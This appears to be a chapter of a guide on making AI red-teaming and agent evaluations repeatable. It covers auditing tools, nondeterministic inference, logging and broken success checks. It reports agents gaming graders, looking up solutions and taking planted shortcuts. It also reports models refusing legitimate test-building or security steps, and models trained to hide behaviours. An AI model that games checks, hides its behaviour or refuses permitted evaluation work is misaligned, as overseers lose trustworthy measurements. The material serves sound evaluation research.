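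The results depend heavily on which models fill the roles. In an experiment on political bias, Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. In another experiment, four models ran the same scenarios against a target instructed to grow increasingly cheerful. The target scored about six points higher than an ordinary model when the other three models ran the conversations, but only one point higher when GPT-5 did, so a team that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the target was normal.

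Repeating a test helps with some of this variation. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that those with very high or very low average scores scored about the same each time. Scenarios in the middle varied a lot, because small differences in the conversation could push the score up or down. For their main results, they generated three separate suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and elicitation rates mostly differed little between suites. This is good evidence that the rate is stable for a given configuration, but it doesn't show that another reasonable configuration would give the same rate, or even rank the models in the same order. When Gupta and colleagues varied how much reasoning the evaluating models did, the rankings of four Claude models for favouring their own work agreed only weakly (a Kendall's W of 0.38, where 1 means identical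 rankings), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always the least biased.

### Checks against people and planted behaviours

Nobody knows how often a real model is sycophantic, so there is no known rate to compare Bloom's results with. Gupta and colleagues tried two substitutes.

The first was human judgment. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the judge and the people ranked the transcripts identically. Agreement was best for very high and very low scores, which helps because the elicitation rate depends only on which side of 7 a score falls. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, so a team that wants to measure one behaviour would need to label its own transcripts.

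The researchers also used the system prompt to instruct a Claude model to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid the instruction from the models that ran and judged the test. Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

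This shows that Bloom can detect a behaviour that is present, but the test was easy. The researchers gave Bloom the same description of the behaviour that they had used to instruct the model, and a developer rarely has such a precise description of a problem it hasn't found yet. Both checks also predate the rebuilt version, so a team using Petri Bloom would have to repeat them with its own auditor and rubric.

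Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a harder test in which the investigator did not know what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An investigating agent talked to each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, compared with 30.9% when the agent could also read transcripts from the first version of Petri, run with its default seeds.

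The average hides large differences between behaviours. With the Petri transcripts, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues blame the default seeds, which mostly created high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't try other seeds, and the transcripts may have distracted the agent from better leads. Either way, many elaborate conversations can miss a behaviour that ordinary chat would reveal.

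### Frozen and adaptive test sets

With a frozen set of attempts, a team can test next year's model on exactly the same inputs. But the set becomes outdated, as a set of goals does, and it lacks any attack method that appeared after the team froze it. An adaptive generator, such as an attacker model or Bloom, keeps producing new tests, but a change in the score may then reflect a change in the target or in the tests.

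Saving the attacks from an adaptive search and reusing them on another assistant doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose an attacker model searches for ways past assistant A and achieves 60 of the 200 goals. The testers save the 60 successful attempts and send them to assistant B, where 20 of them work. Because the list contains only attempts that worked on A, B looks three times as safe, even though a fresh search against B might also achieve 60 goals by other means. The saved attempts are still useful for checking whether a fix to A stops the attacks that prompted it.

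The most basic way to make adaptive tests easier to compare is to archive every attempt, including the failures, together with the response, the score, the settings and the exact version of each model. A success rate can't be calculated from the successes alone. With the full archive, someone else can also rescore the responses or check whether the generator drifted away from the test goals. Dheekonda and colleagues' system records all the prompts, responses, rewrites and scores automatically, so archiving need not take much effort.

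Testers should also report how varied the attempts were, because the number of tests alone doesn't show how much a suite covers. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, for example, a suite of 50 tests contains only ten distinct scenarios, each with four altered copies. There is some evidence that variety also makes testing more effective. In AuditBench, the investigating agent did best when a helper model wrote many different prompts for it. It succeeded 51.6% to 58.0% of the time, compared with about 35% when it used the same techniques without the helper. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and they largely vanished when those models also had the stronger training against confessing.

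A search that involves chance may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how good the generator is. Testers should repeat the whole search with several random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices (unrelated to Petri's seed instructions), and report how much the results vary. Just resending the successful attempts measures the randomness of the target but not of the search.

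Finally, a team can keep some tests fixed and renew the rest. Suppose the company tests B with 100 goals that never change and 100 new ones written for each round under the same threat model. At first the judge flags nine responses in each half. A year later, it flags one of the updated B's responses in the fixed half and eight in the new half. The developers have probably fitted B to the fixed goals, though it's also possible that this year's new goals are harder to refuse. Running the original B on this year's new goals would help to show which explanation is right. If about eight of its responses are flagged too, the update has done little for requests that B hasn't seen before. Reporting only the combined rate, which fell from 9% to 4.5%, would hide the difference between the halves.

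### What a three-hour assessment established

Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, chooses attacks, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. They gave it 68 goals and had it test Llama 4 Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 trials, without any human-written code. They reported a success rate of 85%.

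If a competent person has confirmed even a few of the harmful responses, the run found real failures in an afternoon. The 85% figure is much less reliable. The study's results table lists 401 of the 674 attacks as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so the full success rate was 59.5%, or 62.5% with the partial successes. Dheekonda and colleagues don't say what the 85% is a share of, but it matches the number of "findings", 573, divided by 674. Of these findings, 152 are of low severity, and the remaining 421 match the total of full and partial successes. The 85% therefore appears to include 152 responses that the table counts as refusals.

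The study reports success rates of 96%, 100% and 100% for the agent's three attack methods. No mixture of these can average 85%, so they must have a different denominator from the 85% figure. They may be shares of goals, since the agent attacked each goal about ten times. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them, and the study doesn't report its error rate as a judge. Mazeika and colleagues had good reason to separate the judge that guides a search from the one that gives the final score.

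The claim that the agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours" hasn't been tested directly, because no human team attempted the same 68 goals. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that the run was quick partly because it used few methods and categories. They say a fuller assessment takes days.

Another risk is that the agent will refuse to build the test. The model that organises the work usually has safety training, and a request to write an attack that elicits ransomware looks much like a request for help with crime. Dheekonda and colleagues list misread objectives and poor choices of attack among the agent's possible errors, but not refusals. Gupta and colleagues give each model in Bloom background on the purpose of the test, partly to prevent refusals. In Petri, a refusal by the judge used to crash the test,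 until Meridian Labs changed the software to save the transcript with an empty score and a note that the judge refused.

A refusal by the organising model is easier to miss, because a test that never ran leaves no transcript. Suppose the organising model refuses to build tests for 40 of the company's 200 goals, and attacks on A succeed for 30 of the other 160. The ASR is 18.75% of the goals tested. If the software counts the missing 40 as failed attacks, the reported ASR will be 15%. The missing goals are also likely to be the ones that sounded most dangerous. The testers can catch this by recording how many goals they requested, how many the organising model built tests for, how many ran and how many the judge scored.

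## Running the target so that the result can be repeated

Even when the testers cover every goal, a second run may give a different result. The company's testers sent 200 requests to assistant B, and the judge flagged 18 responses. If they send the same requests tomorrow, the judge may flag 15 or 21, even if they have changed nothing. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, which the testers can often switch off. Some comes from the way servers do arithmetic, and some from a provider's unannounced changes.

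### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software that runs it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different pick can change the rest of the response, including whether the model refuses or answers a borderline request.

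Testers can fix the random seed so that the software makes the same random choices each time. They can also set the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, to zero. The software then always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same response. But commercial services still return different responses to the same prompt at temperature zero.

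*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how large the variation can be. The company's researchers asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and further differences followed.

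The underlying cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each addition, and the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

In the first sum, the 0.1 is rounded away because the number it is added to is so large. When the researchers added the same eight numbers in many random orders, they got 102 different totals.

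The researchers found that the order of addition can change from one request to the next because of how a server groups requests. To save time, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A request that arrives at a busy hour may therefore have its numbers added in a different order from the same request on a quiet night. Many people instead blame the graphics processor, whose cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But when the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, every result was identical down to the last bit.

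The resulting differences are tiny, and they change the response only when two tokens are almost equally likely. A long response has many points where this can happen. The server would give the same response again if it received exactly the same batch, but a user can't know or control other people's requests in the batch.

### What identical answers cost

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. If a kernel splits a sum of 1,000 terms, for instance, it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, however: a smaller model on one graphics processor took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short responses with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the new ones,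 down from 55 before some improvements.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built the remedy into this widely used program for running language models. Operators of live services have less reason to switch it on. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the server had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and its output fell by 56%.

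Two more recent methods reduce the slowdown from making runs repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but controls the shape of the batches they receive, and reports 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the values the software uses to choose between kernels. In the paper's tests on two open models, the built-in repeatable modes of two serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. If such methods hold up outside their developers' tests, testers who run a model themselves will have little reason to give up repeatability for speed.

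Xin and colleagues also measured how often the problem changes the answer that gets scored. They ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K under different server loads with everything else unchanged, and 33 answers changed, or 2.5%. The share in red teaming could be higher or lower, because refusing a harmful request is a different task from solving a mathematics problem. If it were the same, about five of the company's 200 responses from B would change. At most, this would move the count from 18 to 13 or 23, if all five changed the judge's verdict in the same direction. A shift of five is large when the gap between A and B is 12.

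A search that adapts to the target's responses could vary far more. If an attacker model gets a slightly different refusal, it may write a different second message, and by the fifth message the two conversations may have nothing in common. The attacker model and the judge usually run on shared servers too, so their outputs can vary for the same reason.

### Repeatable settings and realistic settings

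Customers usually get randomly sampled responses, and a test at temperature zero examines only one of the many responses that the target could give them. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for relying on this setting. A model that refuses a request at temperature zero may still comply a significant fraction of the time under ordinary sampling, so an attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating the request.

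The right temperature for the company's tests is the one customers get, because under the threat model each assistant runs as customers get it. The testers can then sample several responses to each goal (the number depends on how precise the rate has to be). The results can still be repeated, because random sampling returns the same responses when the seed is fixed and serving is batch-invariant. Xin and colleagues replayed seeded runs of two large models bit for bit.

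However, this works only for testers who control the server. A company that rents a model can't install new kernels on the provider's machines. For most commercial systems, testers can realistically aim to get a similar *rate* on a second run and to keep the original responses so that people can check what the judge scored.

### What a random seed cannot fix

Xin and colleagues write a response as a function of everything that can affect it:

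$$y=F(x,s;M,D,T;B)$$

In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the random seed, $M$ the model's code and parameters, and $D$ the deployment, which includes the serving software and the type of processor. $T$ is the set of values that Detent fixes in advance, and $B$ is the state of the batch. A system is batch-invariant if $y$ is the same for every $B$. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed controls only the randomness of sampling. On a commercial service, testers choose $x$ and perhaps $s$, and the provider controls the rest.

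The provider can change $M$ by putting a different model behind the same name. Suppose the testers run A in March and B in June through a name that always points to the newest version of a model. If the provider updates that model in April, the comparison mixes the company's changes with the provider's. Requesting a specific version reduces this risk, but the surrounding software could still change.

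$D$ can differ when several companies host the same open model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Some providers allow shorter inputs than others, and some use quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory and slightly changes the function the model computes. These differences can be hard to detect from an overall score.

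Even $x$ may not be what the testers think it is. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. Software normally adds these markers automatically, following a pattern called a chat template. If a tester uses the wrong template, the model gets text in a format it wasn't trained on. It will usually still respond, so the tester gets no warning of the mistake.

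Other settings can shorten or block the response. A limit on output length can cut a response off before it reaches the harmful part, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change an ASR considerably. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the target finish, as it would for a real user. Safeguards outside the model, such as a filter on its output, may be on for customers but off for a developer's account. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document which safeguards were on and why. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether an ASR of 9% applies to the model alone or to the product with its safeguards.

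NAAIMES recommends catching a badly served model early by first trying a few items and comparing the results with scores from the developer or other evaluators. The company wrote its own goals, so it has no published scores to compare with. Its testers could instead send the same 20 ordinary questions, each with a short, easily checked answer, before every run. A sudden drop in correct answers would suggest that something about the deployment had changed, though this check might miss a change that affected only refusals.

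### How far settings can move a success rate

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of several such choices. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with an automated search called GCG, using the first 100 prompts from HarmBench. Each goal counted as achieved if any attempt during the search succeeded. They then repeated the experiment with one change at a time to the set-up:

| Set-up | Share of goals achieved |
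|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, 16-bit numbers, strict filter on the search | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
| Standard filter from a public implementation of the search | 78% |
| Search allowed to use characters outside basic English text | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might use any of these six set-ups. The smaller gaps between them are weak evidence, because 100 prompts can't measure a rate very precisely. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%. All the set-ups used the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of six or eight points could still be mostly due to chance. The 30-point difference from the missing system message is very unlikely to be due to chance.

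A second experiment used the older Llama 2 7B, which begins each response with a token for a blank space. The search achieved 91% of the goals when the attack software allowed for this token, and 63% when it didn't. Nobody would see this mistake by reading the responses, because the software removes such spaces when it turns tokens back into text. Beyer and colleagues therefore urge developers to inspect the tokens themselves.

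GCG relies on access to the model's parameters and is designed to force an exact sequence of tokens, so it is especially sensitive to such details. An attacker who only types messages would probably be less affected. Both models are small and old, so the figures are weak evidence about current commercial systems. But in both experiments, the plausible choice or mistake with the largest effect made the model look safer, and a developer who gets a reassuring 47% has little reason to check for a missing system message.

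### A record that a stranger can use

Anyone repeating the company's test needs all these details, but published work often leaves out even simpler ones. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 prompts from a larger public set, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them.

NAAIMES lists what evaluators should keep, including the model version, the provider, the settings, the code commit (an identifier for the exact state of the code) and the full logs of both the target and the judge. This list suits a red-teaming pipeline well. The table below adds other items that a red-teaming study needs and shows, for each item, which kind of repetition would first become impossible without it.

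| What to keep | What it makes possible | Why a stranger needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt and full response, with errors and tool results | Scoring the same logs | A different judge needs the original text |
| The judge's version, instructions, settings and full output | Scoring the same logs | Shows whether a verdict changed because the judge did |
| The purpose of each run, and a list of excluded tests | Scoring the same logs | Separates trial runs from the final one |
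| The target's exact version, provider, date and numerical precision | Running the same pipeline | Identifies the system that the result describes |
| System prompt, chat template, temperature, seed, output limit, reasoning effort and safeguards | Running the same pipeline | Each can change the responses |
| Code commit, and the generator's model and settings | Running the same pipeline | Recreates the way the pipeline wrote its attempts |
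| Success criterion, goal distribution, conditions on the attacker and rules for choosing goals | Repeating the study independently | Allows new goals and code that address the same question |

The purpose of each run can change what its result means. Testers usually try several prompts and settings before the final run. If they choose the ones that worked best on the same goals they later report, the ASR will probably be higher than it would be on new goals. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80% of the remaining data and keeping 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With 200 goals, this would leave only about 40 to 60 for the final result, so the company would need to write more goals or do little tuning. Labelling each run with its purpose lets a stranger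 check that nobody mixed the sets.

Full logs can also expose faults that a table of scores would hide. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Some of the transcripts showed that the agent had sometimes declined to carry out key steps because it considered them too dangerous. The low score partly reflected these refusals, which anyone who had kept only the scores could have mistaken for a lack of skill.

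They cite another fault in AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages showed file paths containing a folder named "benchmark", from which the model could infer that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later, and could not have done so from the model's final responses, because the clue was in messages that the test environment sent to the model.

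*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release evaluation logs by default, with gated access where appropriate. Publishing the logs openly would be a bad idea for most red teaming, because they contain working attacks and harmful responses to them. But a developer can give an independent evaluator private access to the logs, and can publish the settings and the number of excluded tests.

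### How Inspect keeps the record

Keeping track of all this by hand would be tedious, and people would forget things, but evaluation frameworks do much of it automatically. One of the best known is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, it made Inspect open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own evaluations.

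Each Inspect run produces a log file, which according to UK AISI's *Eval Logs* contains the task, model, time, generation settings and number of tokens used, as well as the input, output and score for every test item. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows that the log also records the code revision. A tester can export the configuration from an old log with a command described in UK AISI's *inspect log* and use it to start the next run. Another command rescores a previous run, so a team can try a new judge on old responses without sending any requests to the target.

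Inspect makes it easy to deal with failed tests after a run has finished. One command excludes selected items from the results, and another scores them as empty attempts. In the earlier example of 40 goals that never got a test, excluding them gives an ASR of 18.75%, while scoring them as empty attempts would presumably give 15%. Both calculations are legitimate, so testers have to state in the report which one they used.

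A framework can only record what reaches the tester's computer. If a provider switches to 8-bit numbers or updates a filter without announcing it, the log will show the same model name. The date of the run is then the best clue, because other users may have noticed a change at about the same time.

Beyer and colleagues found that researchers who develop attacks often write their own code because existing toolboxes are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated. Universities also give people little credit for maintaining software. A team can keep a complete record without Inspect, but it will have to write and check the logging code itself.

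### When outsiders repeat a test

Sharing code doesn't guarantee that anyone else can get the same result. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. They could run only five, and couldn't fully reproduce the results of any. The sample is small and comes from another field, but red-teaming researchers depend on commercial models in the same way, often using three at once as the generator, the target and the judge.

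When two teams do disagree, a good record helps them find out why. Suppose the company asks an outside laboratory to repeat its test of B, and the laboratory's judge flags 30 responses instead of 18. The two teams could narrow down the cause in stages:

1. The laboratory scores the company's saved responses with its own judge. If it also gets 18, and flags the same responses, the judges agree on these responses and the difference probably arose earlier.
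2. It compares the exact text that each team sent to B, including the system prompt and the chat markers. If they differ, it corrects its own version and runs the test again.
3. It compares the remaining settings, such as the output limit and the safeguards, and changes them one at a time.
4. If everything matches, both teams run the test again on the same day. If they now agree, the provider may have changed B between the original runs, or the first gap may have been chance.

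Suppose the laboratory finds at the third stage that its account bypassed the output filter, and it gets 19 flagged responses after turning the filter on. Then both original results were correct, but for different target systems. If the company had published only its 9%, the two teams could have argued for months about whose judge was wrong.

The procedure works best when the generator sends fixed requests. If the generator is an attacker model, the laboratory should first send the company's saved attempts, then run a new search to check the generator.

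### When the target is no longer available

All these repetitions except rescoring require a target that still exists. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep its parameters and the software that ran it, and test it again years later. A commercial model is usually available only through its provider. Once the provider withdraws it, outsiders can still rescore the responses in their logs but can no longer send it requests.

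Suppose the company withdraws A after launching B, and researchers publish a new attack method a year later. The testers can measure how well the method works on B, but they can't find out whether A would have resisted it better, because A is gone and the old logs contain no attempts that used the method. They also can't collect more responses from A to make its 15% figure more precise. If they expect to use A as a baseline, they should sample several responses to each goal before the company withdraws it, including some goals they don't plan to report yet.

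The provider of the judge may withdraw that model too, and the company then couldn't score B's new responses with the judge that scored A's. It could still compare the two assistants by scoring both with a new judge, but only if it had kept A's full responses and not just the 30 flags.

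## Testing agents: task environments, shortcuts and containment

A chatbot test produces a file of requests and responses, but an agent also takes actions. It reads its task, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, and it may repeat this loop hundreds of times. If the company gives assistant B access to customers' files and email, the testers will need an environment for B to work in, such as a computer with invented files and a mail server that delivers nothing. They will also need a different kind of judge, because B's own account of what it did may be wrong. Testers often write a success check, a program that inspects the result, for example by looking in the folder to see whether B has deleted a customer's records.

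Each of these parts can distort the score. If the delete command doesn't work in the test environment, B can't delete anything, and the testers may conclude that B is careful.

Risk assessments test agents to find out what they will do that they shouldn't, and what they could do if someone wanted them to, such as break into a network. Much of the evidence about faulty tests comes from ordinary skill benchmarks, especially in programming, but safety decisions depend on these too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company needs accurate measurements of its models' capabilities to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

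### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations into summaries (compaction).

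| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At the same setting, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the harness. The model scores 27 points more at maximum effort than with no reasoning on the Standard harness, but only two points more on the adapter.

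OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier, with its previous model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

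OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the recommendation is sensible for measuring how a product behaves. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparisons between companies, and now publishes both results with labels. In a risk assessment, testers should choose the harness based on the threat model. They should use the product's harness if the attacker can only use the company's product. But if the attacker could build a better harness, a test on a weak one will understate the danger.

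Comparing two models is misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is a smaller improvement over Sol but still a huge one.

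In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its harness by reproducing OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. It also recorded its hardware, since infrastructure can affect the results of coding tests.

### The same task five times

Even with the same harness and the same task, an agent may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers measured what they call outcome consistency:

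$$C_{\mathrm{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and as 0 if the agent solves it half the time. A task solved in four of five runs counts as 0.36.

Two agents can have the same accuracy but very different consistency. An agent that solves the same 60 of 100 tasks on every run has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each of the 100 tasks in three runs out of five has the same accuracy, but a consistency of 0.04. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same researchers, points out that a developer can target the first agent's failures because they are always the same ones. Inconsistency also makes red teaming harder. If an agent deletes records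 without permission on one run in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

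Two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow base for such general findings. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but reasoning models don't offer this setting, so some of the variation may come from ordinary sampling. Five runs also overstate consistency slightly. An agent whose successes depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

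One evaluation used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Agents were more accurate on the clean tasks, and their confidence matched their results better, as one would expect when correct work is no longer marked wrong. Their consistency didn't reliably improve, so grading errors probably don't explain why it was low.

### When the success check is wrong

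Errors like those in τ-bench are common. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound test in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent has completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist that includes, for example, whether every task starts from a clean environment, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity and all ten in how they reported results.

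Some τ-bench airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the check passes if the database hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks and scores 38% overall, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

Safety tests are especially prone to this fault because the right outcome is often that nothing happens. A version of B that crashes on start-up would pass a test that checks whether it deletes a customer's records. The company can run a do-nothing agent through its tests to see what it scores. It can also pair each forbidden action with a harmless task that needs the same tools. If B can't rename a file, then not deleting one is no evidence that it is safe.

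Zhu and colleagues found errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics processors) | Automatic tests vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity), before repair | A trace of an attack in a log counts as a successful attack | 32.5 points too high |
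| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

When a test measures a dangerous skill, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, because it makes the agent look safer than it is. Odd results can reveal faults in the test. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, for example, agents consistently passed one type of task, which led the researchers to another bug in the check.

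Two audits by OpenAI show how much faulty benchmark tasks matter once agents are good. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a real bug in open-source software, and the project's own tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so by then many of the remaining failures were probably due more to the tests than to the models. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a few months later it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken as well.

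The audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that models fail, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which incorrect fixes passed the tests for 5.2% of the tasks. To measure a check's error rate, a team also has to read some of the solutions that passed.

Testers can also red-team the benchmark itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Cheung, 2026) describes an automated system that searches benchmarks for exploitable flaws. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task.

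### Shortcuts that agents take

A capable agent may look for the fault in a test that a do-nothing agent would pass only by accident. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched its old transcripts for such cases and reported two kinds in late 2025. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have access to, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, the agent passes the check without doing the task, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the tests.

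Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up a solution online and one in which o3 did. o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by fitting its code to the tests. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right.

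These models are old now, and more recent tests have found much more cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven agents took them in 57.1% of runs. An explicit rule against this reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, although for GPT-5.4 it fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Forbidding cheating is therefore not enough to prevent it. The overall rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary tests, which may offer fewer shortcuts.

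The evaluation non-profit METR ran into the problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On its usual harness, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated:

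| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

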